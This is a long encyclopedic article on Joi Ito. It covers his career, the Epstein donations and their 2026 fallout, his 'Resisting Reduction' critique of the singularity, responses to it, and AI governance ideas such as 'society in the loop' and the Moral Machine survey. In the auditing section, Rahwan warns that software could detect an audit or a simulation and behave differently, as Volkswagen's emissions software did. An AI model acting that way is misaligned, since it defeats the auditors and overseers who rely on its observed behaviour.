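# Joi Ito on artificial intelligence: his "Resisting Reduction" critique of the singularity and his AI governance work

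## Who Joi Ito is and how he came to work on AI

Joichi "Joi" Ito (伊藤穰一, born in Kyoto in 1966) is a Japanese entrepreneur, investor and writer. From 2011 to 2019 he directed the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a research laboratory for technology and design. Since 2023 he has been president of Chiba Institute of Technology, a private university near Tokyo. In debates about artificial intelligence he is best known for "Resisting Reduction", a 2017 manifesto against the belief in a coming technological singularity, and for his part in the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which MIT and Harvard began running the same year.

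Ito's views on AI come from his reading in cybernetics and ecology and from his work starting companies, running non-profits and raising money for other people's research. He did not come to the subject as an AI researcher. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, on its page *Joichi Ito*, lists him as a computer scientist and company founder but places him in its section for leadership, policy and communications, and the section fits him better than the listing.

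### From internet companies to the Media Lab

Ito spent much of his childhood near Detroit, where his mother worked for a company founded by the inventor Stanford Ovshinsky. Ovshinsky liked Ito and gave him work alongside scientists when he was 13. A year later Ito moved back to Japan. He later left a computer science course at Tufts and then a physics course at the University of Chicago, complaining that his teachers wanted him to memorise formulas rather than understand things intuitively. He worked as a DJ in Chicago nightclubs and later ran a club in Tokyo.

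He had been using a modem since his teens, when few people in Japan did. He later founded PSINet Japan, an internet provider, and Infoseek Japan, a search engine, and co-founded Digital Garage, a technology company that now works mostly in payments. He invested early in Flickr, Last.fm and Kickstarter, and sat on the boards of the Mozilla Foundation and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. In 2006 he became chairman of Creative Commons, the non-profit that publishes the free licences that authors use to let others copy and adapt their work, and he later served as its chief executive.

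Ito co-founded Safecast after the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011. The Japanese government was publishing little radiation data that residents could use, so Safecast's volunteers built cheap Geiger counters with GPS, carried them around the country and uploaded the readings. These readings make up the world's largest open dataset of background radiation.

MIT chose Ito as the Media Lab's fourth director the next month, and he started in September 2011, still without a degree. Larry Smarr, who ran a research institute in California, called the choice "radical, but brilliant". The lab had a budget of about $75 million a year, most of it from membership fees paid by about 90 companies. Because the lab pooled these fees, its faculty and 230 graduate students could skip most of the usual grant-writing, but the director had to do a great deal of fundraising. The scandal that ended his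 directorship and the later charge that his AI ethics work served technology companies both grew out of this fundraising.

In 2016 Ito and colleagues at the lab founded the *Journal of Design and Science* with the MIT Press. Authors posted essays online, and public comments from readers replaced the usual closed peer review. The journal was meant for what Ito liked to call "antidisciplinary" work, which fits no existing field, unlike interdisciplinary work, in which specialists from several fields collaborate. "Resisting Reduction" appeared there in 2017.

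### The vocabulary: singularity, reduction, systems, feedback

The singularity is a predicted point at which AI improves so fast that it surpasses human abilities and people can no longer forecast its progress. The statistician I. J. Good described the usual mechanism in 1965. If a machine could do every intellectual task better than people, it could also design better machines than they can, so it would build a better machine, which would build a better one still. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called this the "singularity" in a widely read 1993 essay, and in 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted it would happen in 2045. Ito calls anyone who expects it a Singularitarian, whether they welcome it or fear it.

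Ito uses "reduction" to mean treating a complex thing as if a few measurable quantities captured all that matters about it, such as treating a school as its test scores or a country as its GDP. Scientists also simplify when they isolate one variable, usually for good reason. Simplifying becomes a problem when people forget what they left out and begin to run the school according to its test scores.

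On this view, reduction does the most damage in complex adaptive systems, such as ecosystems and economies, whose many interacting parts adjust to one another. Suppose a farmer sprays against an insect. The spray also kills the wasps that ate the insect, and the few insects that survive have resistant offspring, so after some seasons the farmer may have more pests than at the start. Knowing how each species behaved before the spraying would not have been enough to predict this, because their behaviour and numbers changed in response.

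Ito starts from the work of Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback. During the Second World War, Wiener worked on predicting the paths of aircraft so that guns could hit them. His *Cybernetics* (1948) treats animals and machines together because both measure the results of their actions, compare them with a goal and correct the difference. A thermostat, the standard simple example, does this to hold a room at 20 degrees. In first-order cybernetics, the person who studies or designs the feedback loop is outside it, like the engineer who picks the thermostat's temperature.

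Second-order cybernetics, which Heinz von Foerster and others developed from around 1970, treats the observer or designer as part of the system. In a family with one thermostat, for example, whoever sets it also feels the cold, pays the bill and hears the complaints, and then changes the setting. The goal therefore changes too, and nobody can choose the right temperature from outside the system. Wiener had already worried, in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), about people serving as components in machines and organisations whose goals no one had examined. Ito's critique of AI combines that worry with the second-order view, treating engineers as part of the systems they build.

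Ito organised his doctoral dissertation, "The Practice of Change", around the same terms. Keio University in Japan awarded him a PhD in media and governance for it in 2018. He asks how anyone can understand interconnected complex adaptive systems and intervene in them usefully, and he draws many of his cases from his own career.

### The principles of *Whiplash*

Ito had put much of this into popular form in *Whiplash* (2016), written with the journalist Jeff Howe. Their premise is that technology now changes faster than institutions can plan for, and they offer nine principles for coping:

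- emergence over authority
- pull over push
- compasses over maps
- risk over safety
- disobedience over compliance
- practice over theory
- diversity over ability
- resilience over strength
- systems over objects

The Media Lab's list of principles had "learning over education" where the book has "diversity over ability". "Over" expresses a priority, so Ito and Howe are not rejecting the second item in each pair, such as maps in "compasses over maps".

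In hindsight, several of these read like a draft of his position on AI. Preferring compasses to maps means choosing a direction and leaving the route open, because a map is only as good as the survey behind it. Someone who thinks this way will distrust forecasts that put a date on superhuman AI, which have no such survey behind them, and will first want to settle which values people are guided by. "Emergence over authority" means that useful order often grows out of many small decisions with no one in charge, as in an ant colony or on Wikipedia. That fits poorly with any plan in which a few engineers, or one very capable machine, work out what is best for everybody. "Systems over objects" means that designers should judge a device by its effect on its surroundings. They would judge a self-driving car by the streets and traffic it produces, and not only by how well it drives.

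"Risk over safety" is harder to reconcile with what came later. The principle suits cheap start-ups, where a failed experiment costs little and mostly hurts the people who chose to try it. Ito's earlier public writing took a similar view. In a 2011 essay for *The New York Times* he argued that lighter regulation helps innovation, and in 2013 he advised cities to get out of young people's way. By December 2016 his emphasis had changed. In "Well-Intentioned Uses of Technology Can Go Wrong", published in the same newspaper, he warned that machines which extend human intelligence can amplify the worst of a society along with the best, and he called for a framework for how ethics, government, education and the media should develop alongside them. He never withdrew the older principle, and it is unclear how far it applies when the people taking a risk are not the ones who would be harmed.

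By then, AI had become his main public subject. In 2016 he discussed it with President Barack Obama for *Wired* and worked with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on plans for what became the Initiative. The manifesto came out in 2017, and a joint Harvard–MIT course followed in 2018.

### The resignation of 2019

Jeffrey Epstein was an American financier who pleaded guilty in 2008 to two felonies, one of them procuring a person under 18 for prostitution. Ito met him at a conference in February 2013. The fullest account of what followed is *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020), by the law firm Goodwin Procter, which MIT hired to investigate. It lists six donations from Epstein to the Media Lab between 2013 and 2017, totaling $525,000. Of this, $300,000 supported the work of Joscha Bach, an AI researcher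 whom Epstein had introduced to Ito. Epstein also put $1.25 million into Ito's private ventures, with $250,000 going to a company and $1 million to an investment fund that Ito managed.

Within weeks of the first meeting, a member of the lab's staff warned Ito that Epstein "might not be an individual the Lab should work with". When the same person raised the concern again in June 2013, Ito replied that he knew the history and was "treading carefully". He kept seeking larger sums until 2018, including $12 million for fellowships in "antidisciplinary science", but none of the larger gifts came.

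The donations became public in the summer of 2019, after Epstein's arrest on federal sex-trafficking charges. Ito apologised and at first stayed on. Two well-known researchers at the lab, Ethan Zuckerman and J. Nathan Matias, said they would leave, while hundreds of faculty, students and alumni signed a petition supporting Ito. On September 6 *The New Yorker* published an article by Ronan Farrow on the lab's efforts to hide its dealings with Epstein. Ito called it "full of factual errors", but he stepped down less than a day after it appeared, as Tracy and Hsu (2019) reported in *The New York Times*. He also gave up his MIT professorship, a visiting professorship at Harvard, the chairmanship of the company PureTech Health, and his seats on the boards of the MacArthur Foundation, the Knight Foundation and The New York Times Company.

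Goodwin Procter, whose findings MIT published in January 2020, blamed others at MIT as well as Ito. Three MIT vice presidents had known of Epstein's conviction and approved his gifts from 2013 on, provided that they stayed small and unpublicised. Because MIT had no policy on controversial donors, Braceras and colleagues could not call the decision a breach of policy and instead called it the result of "collective and significant errors in judgment". They also found that MIT's president, Rafael Reif, had not known about the donations. Two further findings helped Ito. MIT News' *MIT releases results of fact-finding on engagements with Jeffrey Epstein* reports that the investigators found no evidence for Epstein's boast that he had arranged gifts to the lab from Bill Gates and the investor Leon Black. MIT News' *Jeffrey Epstein and MIT* (2020) explains that, contrary to press reports, MIT's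 donor database had never labelled Epstein "disqualified", a label that would only have meant he was an inactive donor.

Other findings went against Ito. He and Seth Lloyd, a professor of physics and engineering, had driven the donations, with no push from the central administration. Epstein had visited the campus at least nine times without the senior leadership knowing. The Executive Committee of the MIT Corporation, the university's governing body, wrote of Ito's "central role" in bringing Epstein into MIT and regretted that nobody had heeded the staff who objected. Axios' *MIT investigation reveals Epstein-related loophole* (2020) highlighted Ito's suggestion that one might "swap donations with someone else's foundation". The suggestion is a reason to suspect the Gates and Black gifts, but the investigators found no sign that the money was Epstein's.

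### Japan, and the documents of 2026

Ito rebuilt his career in Japan. In 2021 the government planned to give him the top administrative post at its new Digital Agency but dropped the plan because of the Epstein money, according to Jiji Press' *有識者会議に伊藤氏起用 事務方トップに一時浮上* (2021). On September 7 the agency instead named him to a panel of 12 outside experts, which it said was only advisory. That November he became director of a new research centre at Chiba Institute of Technology, and on July 1, 2023 he became president of the university, as Digital Garage (2023) announced. From 2024 he also advised the Global Startup Campus Initiative, a 64 billion yen (about $407 million) government project to build an innovation hub in Tokyo with leading universities. In October 2025 Kazakhstan appointed him to its national AI council.

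Ito's involvement was causing problems for the startup campus before any new documents appeared. MIT, Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Keio all backed away when Japan approached them as partners, according to NDTV's *Forced To Quit Over Epstein Ties, How Joichi Ito Rebuilt His Career*, which summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*. A dean at Carnegie Mellon wrote in 2025 that the university would not join any project "that involves Joi".

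Between December 2025 and January 2026, the US Department of Justice released millions of documents on Epstein, including thousands of emails between him and Ito. *The New York Times* put the number of emails above 4,000. Jeffrey Hall, a lecturer at Kanda University of International Studies writing for the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan, FCCJ (2026), put it above 8,000. Hall describes a friendship that went well beyond fundraising, but cites a Japanese journalist, Taro Iwata, who found no proof in the files that Ito had committed a crime.

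In *Regarding Media Coverage Concerning Our University's President*, a statement of February 28, 2026, Chiba Institute of Technology said that its trust in Ito was unchanged and that Goodwin Procter had already examined all of his emails with Epstein. The claim about the emails is overstated. Braceras and colleagues had warned of gaps in what they could review, particularly in emails outside MIT's system, text messages and deleted emails, and they had read only the MIT emails that matched their search terms.

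Ito (2026) replied in March, expressing regret for the concern the coverage had caused. He wrote that he had never seen evidence of Epstein's crimes and stressed that MIT's senior leaders had approved the donations. The record supports him on the approval and on the "disqualified" label. He also wrote that the investigation had confirmed that he broke no law or policy. The investigators did conclude that accepting the money violated no policy, but the broader clearance that MIT News quotes, covering law, policy and personal gain, applies to members of MIT's senior team, which did not include Ito.

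In the same statement he announced that he would leave both government advisory roles on March 31. He said that his term at the startup campus was ending with its first goals met and that he wanted to devote himself to the university. The newspaper *Sankei* had already reported that the government would not reappoint him because of Epstein. An official in charge of the project denied that anyone had decided this and called Ito's expertise "vital", according to Reuters' *Epstein Fallout Spills Over to Japan* (2026). Digital Garage announced in late February that he would retire as an executive by the end of March and leave its board in June, without giving a reason. He remained president of Chiba Institute of Technology, whose *Changing the Future of Japan* still listed him in that role in May 2026.

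## The argument of "Resisting Reduction" and the answers to it

Ito had long planned to write a manifesto against the singularity. In 2017 the literary agent John Brockman invited him to discuss Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* with a group of thinkers, and the discussion influenced the text. Ito posted a draft in October, and the Media Lab dates his *Resisting Reduction* (2017) to November 14. Boing Boing (2017) described version 1.0 as a major advance on the draft and noted that Ito was still asking readers for revisions.

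### From photosynthesis to the singularity

*Designing our Complex Future with Machines*, the version on Ito's website, begins with photosynthesis. A plant uses sunlight to turn water and carbon dioxide into glucose and oxygen, which other organisms turn into other molecules. Ito calls such molecules "currencies" because cells in effect trade them. Unlike money, they have no exchange rate. A cell with spare oxygen cannot swap it for whatever it lacks, so a shortage of any one ingredient can stop its growth. When a currency builds up, other organisms evolve to live on the surplus. Ito argues that life came to regulate itself this way, with nobody in charge.

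Human societies run mainly on money and power, and money buys nearly everything else. A company can therefore keep growing by pursuing money alone, and Ito thinks many institutions have lost sight of their original purposes by doing so. He compares them to cancers, whose cells keep growing, whereas healthy cells limit their growth in response to their surroundings and even destroy themselves if they end up in the wrong organ.

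Ito sees belief in the singularity as the same worship of growth, applied to computing. In his account, people in Silicon Valley grew rich using computers to solve problems that others had called impossible, which strengthened their belief that computers could solve everything else. He describes this as positive feedback, in which a change produces more of the same change, with very little negative feedback to correct it. He calls the result a religion. He expects Singularitarians to object that they rely on evidence, and answers that they extrapolate from trends and take the rest on faith. He adds that corporations are arguably superintelligent already, since they outlive their members and are more than the sum of their parts. He thinks anyone who expects superintelligence to solve the world's problems should look at what corporations have done with their power.

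Ito then disputes the forecast itself, arguing that growth in nature follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first but levels off as it meets limits, as it does in a pandemic. He also denies that the world is "knowable" in the way that Singularitarians assume, and gives two examples of people who reorganised society around a partial theory. Schools adopted drill and practice after the psychologist B. F. Skinner described how rewards reinforce behaviour, though the method suits only a narrow range of learning. Eugenicists greatly oversimplified genetics, and their movement helped fuel the Nazi genocide. Finally, Ito quotes the designer Kevin Slavin's line "You're Not Stuck In Traffic--You Are Traffic" to argue that designers are part of the systems they work on.

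The ecosystem analogy is the weakest part of Ito's argument. Oxygen, one of the currencies in his example, probably poisoned much of the life on Earth when it first built up in the air more than two billion years ago. Life adapted, but that took far longer than any society could wait. His criticism of single measures still holds, because it is based on schools and companies as much as on cells.

### Humility over control

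Ito concludes that designers should stop trying to steer systems from outside, because they belong to those systems and cannot fully know them. He calls this "Humility over Control", in the style of the *Whiplash* principles. The accompanying method is participant design, in which the people who will live with a system help to build it. Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, Ito wanted social advocates, lawyers, artists and philosophers involved from the outset, because auditing a platform afterwards means trying to reverse effects that are hard to undo.

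Ito takes his theory of change from Donella Meadows, a systems scientist who ranked the places where people can intervene in a system. Numbers such as taxes and standards are near the bottom of her list. Rules rank higher, goals rank higher still, and paradigms, the shared beliefs that produce the goals, are near the top. For instance, a government could raise a social media company's fine for harmful posts (a number) or require the company to open its algorithms to auditors (a rule). By her ranking, more would change if people stopped believing that a site is better the longer its users stay on it (a paradigm).

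Ito thinks beliefs of this kind change through culture. He quotes Andrew Fletcher, a Scottish politician who in 1707 preferred writing a nation's songs to making its laws, and he admires the priests of Ise Shrine in Japan, who have rebuilt it every twenty years for 1,300 years. He wants people to work on laws and technology too, but puts most of his hope in the music and art of the young. This is hard to act on, because nobody can schedule a change of culture, and someone worried about the AI systems of the next five years needs something quicker.

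Instead of growth, Ito proposes that systems increase a "flourishing function", and he says people can measure how creatively a system adapts and how resilient it is. But once a school or company has a flourishing score, its managers can focus on raising the score rather than on helping it flourish. Using several measures reduces this danger, and Ito asks for a diverse array of them, but he does not explain how to choose between them when they conflict.

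### Extended intelligence and the Council

Ito proposed "extended intelligence" as an alternative to "artificial intelligence" before the manifesto. An Italian blog post, *Intelligenza estesa*, quoted his essay "Extended Intelligence" on February 26, 2016. In a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Extended Intelligence*, Ito suggests that intelligence has always resided in networks of minds and tools, and that AI adds new pieces to an existing network.

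Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads X-rays. The usual test is whether the program beats the radiologists. On Ito's view, people should judge the whole hospital, including whether doctors catch the program's mistakes, whether patients get treatment sooner, and whether junior doctors still learn to read X-rays themselves.

Ito repeated the idea for a wider readership in the *Wired* article *Forget about artificial intelligence, extended intelligence is the future*. When the Berkman Klein Center shared the article in April 2019, it highlighted a sentence that also appears in the manifesto. In it, Ito argues that people should design systems that act as responsible parts of larger ones instead of trying to "control or design or even understand systems". Taken literally, this defeats itself, since nobody can make a component responsible and robust without understanding a good deal about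 it. A more charitable reading is that engineers should not wait for a complete understanding of the society their product will enter, or pretend to have one.

After a meeting in December 2017, the Media Lab and the standards arm of IEEE, a worldwide professional body for engineers, launched an organisation to support the idea, the Council on Extended Intelligence, on June 22, 2018. Its founding statement, in MIT Media Lab's *Council on Extended Intelligence*, rejects the idea that growth means speed or size alone. Ito told WIRED, in *A plea for AI that serves humanity*, that it was more accurate to think of machines as adding to collective intelligence than as adversaries.

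The council's first product was *The Case for Extended Intelligence*, a February 2019 report. Three teams wrote it, one on extended intelligence, one on people's control over their personal data, and one on measures of progress other than GDP. The council attached a survey for readers, planned with Arizona State University to hold public discussions in twelve cities, and promised a follow-up by the end of the year.

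In 2016 Ito described extended intelligence as something that any network of people and machines already had. The council redefined it in 2019 as an awareness that comes from designing technology together, around shared values, for the good of people and the environment. A stock exchange full of trading programs has extended intelligence in the earlier sense but probably not in the later one. The later definition is an ideal rather than a description, and it includes no test an engineer could use to check whether a product meets it.

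The members also disagreed about machines. Edson Prestes wanted to keep the word "intelligence" for humans and speak only of machines' "capabilities", while Hruy Tsegaye thought a future general AI could be intelligent and perhaps conscious. Sara Rendtorff-Smith accepted that AI extends people and asked "an extension of whom?" That is a good question to ask about Ito's whole proposal, because the X-ray program might extend the doctors, the hospital's owners or the company that sold it.

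### How much the S-curve proves

The S-curve is the easiest part of Ito's case to check with numbers. An ability that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 2^t after t years if it has no limit. With a ceiling of 1,000, the standard S-curve formula gives 1,000 / (1 + 999/2^t). This grows almost as fast at first and then flattens, and a higher ceiling only delays the flattening.

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
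|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |

After three years the curves differ by less than 1%, and no measurement of AI ability is that precise. Ito is therefore right that early data cannot show that growth will continue without limit, but neither can they show that the limit is close.

A ceiling does not by itself keep AI below human level either. If human ability is 100 on this scale, the unlimited curve passes it after about 6.6 years, and the curve with a ceiling of 1,000 passes it about eight weeks later. Ito's argument counts against superhuman AI only if the ceiling is near 100, and he gives no reason to think it is.

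The growth in AI's capacity for long tasks shows the difficulty. *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk hosted by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, described this capacity as doubling about every seven months. At that rate, models would be able to do a full day's intellectual work, with a 50% chance of success, in early 2027. By December 2026 the strongest models were often finishing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so the trend had not yet slowed, at least for software.

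Ito also describes believers as awaiting a day when "all curves go vertical". Exponential growth never does this, because it has a finite value at every date. A curve goes vertical only if the doublings speed up. If one doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three months and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. No physical process can double infinitely many times, but one could speed up in this way for a while before it hit a limit. Whether AI might do so depends on an argument about feedback that Ito hardly discusses.

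### The intelligence explosion

That argument, about machines that design better machines, is I. J. Good's. The philosopher David Chalmers set it out carefully in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguishes AI at human level, AI+ that surpasses the most intelligent human, and AI++ that is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that AI will arrive within centuries, that AI+ will follow within decades of AI, and that AI++ will follow within decades of AI+. Each premise is conditional on nothing intervening, such as a war, a disaster or a decision not to build the machines.

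This argument does not require intelligence to grow forever. Chalmers accepts that intelligence may have a limit but sees little reason to expect it near the human level. The argument does not require a fully knowable world either. It requires only a machine that plans better than people, even if the world is too complex for either to understand fully. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player even though they cannot calculate most positions to the end of the game.

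The argument does need each gain in intelligence to produce a comparable gain in the next design. If every generation of machines builds a successor 10% better than itself, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as capable as the original. If the improvement halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, capability levels off at about 21% above the original. Ito's point about negative feedback can be read as the claim that AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it. In that form, it is a serious objection that can be tested against evidence.

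Many people who expect an intelligence explosion also fear it. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would be the last invention they needed to make, but only if it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge listed human extinction as a possible outcome. Ito acknowledges in one sentence that not all believers welcome the singularity, but most of what he writes about faith and salvation applies only to those who do. People who fear the singularity share his doubt that a very powerful system would somehow learn to regulate itself, but they want more control over the machines, while Ito asks designers to seek less.

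### Trends and forecasts

The trend in the length of tasks AI can complete is not enough to tell whether AI has begun to speed up its own improvement. A constant doubling time of seven months is ordinary exponential growth, which people could produce without help from AI by spending more on computers and researchers each year. If AI were speeding up its own development, the doubling time should shrink, unless the research was getting harder just as fast.

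Forecasters have interpreted the progress differently. According to the Limitless Podcast's notes, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once gave a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040, although he doubted that the models of the time showed true intelligence.

In a podcast episode transcribed in Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued that AGI will take longer to arrive. They compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which involved new forms of farming, transport, law, finance and city life as well as more horsepower, and they expected AI to need similarly broad changes.

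Erdil and Besiroglu's reasoning is close to Ito's, since they looked at the whole system and distrusted forecasts built on one quantity. But they still expected a great economic transition, with very smart AI systems as one part of it. Seeing the economy as a complex system can be a reason to expect a slower transition without being a reason to rule it out.

### The essay competition and "Making Kin with the Machines"

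In February 2018, Ito (2018) announced a call by the MIT Press and the Media Lab for essays responding to his manifesto. More than 260 people sent abstracts, and the journal invited 50 of them to write full essays, according to MIT ACT, the university's programme in art, culture and technology. Reviewers who did not know the authors' names chose ten winners, each of which received $10,000. MIT News reported that summer, in *Reveling in a complex, unknowable future*, that the subjects ranged from social work to chronic disease.

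In *Making Kin with the Machines*, one of the winning essays, Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018) challenge Ito's idea of what AI is for. They welcome his claim that everything interconnects, and point out that Indigenous people have been saying so for millennia, but they object that he still puts humans at the centre. He wants human flourishing, and he praises IEEE for writing AI guidelines around human well-being. They propose widening the "circle of relationships" to include machines, as many Indigenous traditions already include animals, rivers and stones. They stress that there is no single Indigenous view, and three of the four authors write from their own traditions.

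Noelani Arista, a historian of Hawaii, starts from the story of Hāloa, a stillborn child from whose buried body grew the first taro plant, the staple food of Hawaiians. His younger brother and every generation since have tended the plant and eaten from it. Such relations should be *pono*, or balanced, and Arista argues that a single measure cannot capture that balance. In her view, today's AI is not *pono* because it makes its developers richer and more powerful and gives little back.

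Archer Pechawis, a Plains Cree artist, reports that at a dinner party in 2018 most of his Native friends opposed accepting AIs as kin, some of them fiercely. One guest later wrote that companies had already advanced AI as an exploitative technology. Keith Goulet, a keeper of Cree language and knowledge, would accept an AI, but adds that people treat a baby giraffe and a baby grandchild differently. More than a rogue machine, Pechawis fears powerful systems serving governments and corporations with the values that led to genocide against Indigenous peoples. He suggests programming languages grounded in Cree thought, but concedes that Indigenous developers could produce only a tiny share of the world's AI.

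Suzanne Kite, an Oglala Lakota artist, writes about the materials machines are made of. In Lakota thought, stones can have spirits, and people can form relationships with them. AI hardware is made of metals and minerals, so Kite argues that anyone in a relationship with an AI is also in one with the mines that supplied it. She declines to rank which beings are intelligent enough to deserve respect, because people have used such rankings to justify slavery.

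It is fair to criticise the manifesto as human-centred, but less fair to say the same of Ito's earlier writing. Answering the website Edge's annual question for 2015, Ito wrote that algorithms might be just another part of a complex ecosystem, like trees and stones, and that believing humans are special may have done more harm than humility could. Lewis and colleagues take this idea further and attach duties to it.

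Their proposal also conflicts with the Council on Extended Intelligence, another product of the manifesto. Amandeep Gill, a council member, warned against "leaking agency to software", because people who treat a program as an agent may forget the company behind it. The dinner guest had a similar worry. Kite's focus on mines partly answers this worry because it draws attention to the people who dig and profit. Lewis and colleagues admit that they do not know whether frameworks like theirs can become general guidelines.

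### Design justice

*Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*, by Sasha Costanza-Chock, then a professor of civic media at MIT, gives a concrete example of a person harmed by reduction. It opens at an airport body scanner in Detroit. The operator must press a button for male or female, and the machine compares the traveller's body with a statistical norm for that sex. Costanza-Chock is transgender and nonbinary, so either button leads to an alarm and a body search. Most other travellers never notice the assumption that every body fits one of the two norms. Costanza-Chock thinks AI is far more likely to do harm through thousands of small encounters like this one than through a spectacular singularity.

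Costanza-Chock also corrects Ito's account of the cause. Ito mostly blames the pursuit of profit, but Costanza-Chock replies that blaming capitalism alone is itself a reduction, because racism and sexism combine with it. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw described a case in which Black women sued General Motors for discrimination. The court left them with no claim because the company hired women, though those women were white, and because it found too little evidence of bias against Black people in general. An audit that checks an AI system for bias by sex and then separately by race can also miss bias against Black women. Developers can address this by testing for combinations of race and sex, which is more definite guidance than "humility over control".

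### From "Resisting Reduction" to "Against Reduction"

Ito planned from the start to turn the manifesto and its replies into a book. A French bookseller listed *Resisting Reduction* for September 23, 2019, and marked it unavailable. A German listing gave the date as February 4, 2020, with Ito as editor and nine essays alongside his own.

On October 5, 2021, the MIT Press published a different volume, *Against Reduction* (Arista, Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 2021). It lists ten joint authors and no editor, and Kate Darling, who studies the ethics of robots, wrote the introduction. It keeps seven of the winning essays and moves Ito's manifesto to an appendix. The press made these changes after Ito resigned from MIT, though the timing alone does not show why.

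The publisher's description of *Against Reduction* is milder than the manifesto. According to the description, people need not always resist reduction, since simplifying helps them make sense of complicated situations, and the skill is knowing when to do it. The subtitle also changed, from "Designing Our Complex Future with Machines" to "Designing a Human Future with Machines". The first chapter, "Making Kin with the Machines", opens by denying that man is the centre of creation.

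## Governing AI: the Obama conversation, the Harvard–MIT Initiative and its critics

Ito was working on AI policy well before the manifesto appeared. In August 2016 he discussed AI with President Obama in the Roosevelt Room of the White House, and Scott Dadich, the editor-in-chief of *Wired*, moderated. Obama was guest-editing the magazine's November issue and had picked Ito for the conversation, as MIT News reported when *Wired* published it that October.

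Obama distinguished generalised AI, the science-fiction kind that becomes smarter than people, from specialised AI. According to Inverse, he thought popular culture had influenced how people saw the technology, which was already "seeping into our lives" without their noticing. His worries were that AI could eliminate jobs, hold down wages and increase inequality.

Ito worried more about the people building AI. In SiliconANGLE's *Barack Obama on artificial ‘white male’ intelligence* (2016), he complained that developers, most of them white men, expect machines to sort out "all the messy stuff like politics and society", and he asked whose values they will build in. He made the same complaint about Singularitarians a year later in his manifesto, "Resisting Reduction".

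Obama wanted the government to regulate AI lightly and invest heavily in research, according to Futurism's *Obama: Synthetic Intelligence Will Totally Transform Our Future*. He regretted that American society had become less committed to basic research. Ito pointed out that academics with government help would once have led such work, but businesses now owned most of the billion-dollar laboratories. The two men differed more in emphasis than in substance, but Ito's point makes light regulation look riskier, because it leaves most of the decisions to the companies that own the laboratories.

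### Society in the loop

Ito's answer to the question of whose values should count was "society in the loop", a phrase he took from Iyad Rahwan, who ran a research group at the Media Lab. The concept extends an older engineering idea, the human in the loop, in which a person supervises an automated system and steps in when it goes wrong, as a pilot does with an autopilot.

In a June 2016 blog post, Ito described a meeting of philosophers, clergy and technologists at which some of the group proposed replacing judges with machines for decisions such as bail and parole. Ito thought it reasonable to assume that machines would be much more accurate. A philosopher and several of the clergy objected that society needs human judges, even if they get fewer answers right. One compromise was to keep a judge in the loop, but Ito saw that the judge might overrule the machine when it was right, or come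 to trust it and stop checking. The other was to let the public train, test and audit the machine until people felt that it represented them, as a good government does. Ito hoped that the public might then also accept responsibility for the harm the machine caused.

*Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) defined the idea more formally as a human in the loop plus a social contract. A pilot who supervises an autopilot serves a goal that everyone on the plane shares, which is to land safely. There is no such agreement on the goals of an algorithm that steers millions of cars or picks the news for millions of voters. People must first settle how to trade one value against another, such as privacy against security, and who gains and who loses. A car that always puts its passengers' safety first, for example, may be more dangerous to pedestrians.

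Somebody then has to check that the algorithm follows the agreed terms. Rahwan thinks reading its source code would reveal little, because discrimination often comes from the way code and data interact. He suggests auditors who study its behaviour instead, for instance by sending made-up job applications to a hiring program. He also warns that software could behave differently during an audit. Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. A self-driving car might likewise detect a simulation, so auditors would have to keep monitoring it on real roads.

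Rahwan accepts that ordinary people cannot master every technical question, but he wants them to shape the values by which experts and algorithms are judged. His comparison with government is weakest on enforcement, because users cannot vote out an algorithm the way voters can remove a government. He calls for regulation and industry standards but does not work out who would make a company comply.

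### The Moral Machine

Rahwan's group had already built a tool for asking the public, a website called the Moral Machine that opened in June 2016. It shows visitors a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing one of two groups, and asks which group the car should spare. The groups vary in nine ways, including age, sex, number, social status and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 40 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

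For each factor, they calculated how much it changed a character's chance of survival, averaging over everything else in the scene. The figure for age was 0.49, meaning that young characters' chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than old characters'. Since one group always dies, this means visitors choosing between young and old spared the young about three times in four. The other strong preferences were for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer.

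Countries fell into three broad clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a "Southern" one made up largely of Latin American countries. This preference conflicts with the rules that a German government commission proposed in 2017, which forbid cars to choose between people by age.

The survey's main limitation is that visitors selected themselves. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not match any country's population, and they tell policymakers not to treat the survey as the final word. The huge number of answers reduces random error but does not correct this bias. The scenarios also assume that the car knows exactly who everyone is and who will die, which no real car does.

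Even a perfect sample would not settle how to use the answers. *Machine Ethics* objects that ethics is not a matter of imitating the majority, and that parents would be outraged if schools taught it that way. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* adds that programming cars to follow the strongest preferences would give different results in different regions, since Eastern respondents cared more about sparing people who crossed legally than about sparing the young. Awad and colleagues hoped that governments would respond with proper public consultations. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a "hybrid" approach, which some scholars favour, that combines lay people's intuitions with expert judgment.

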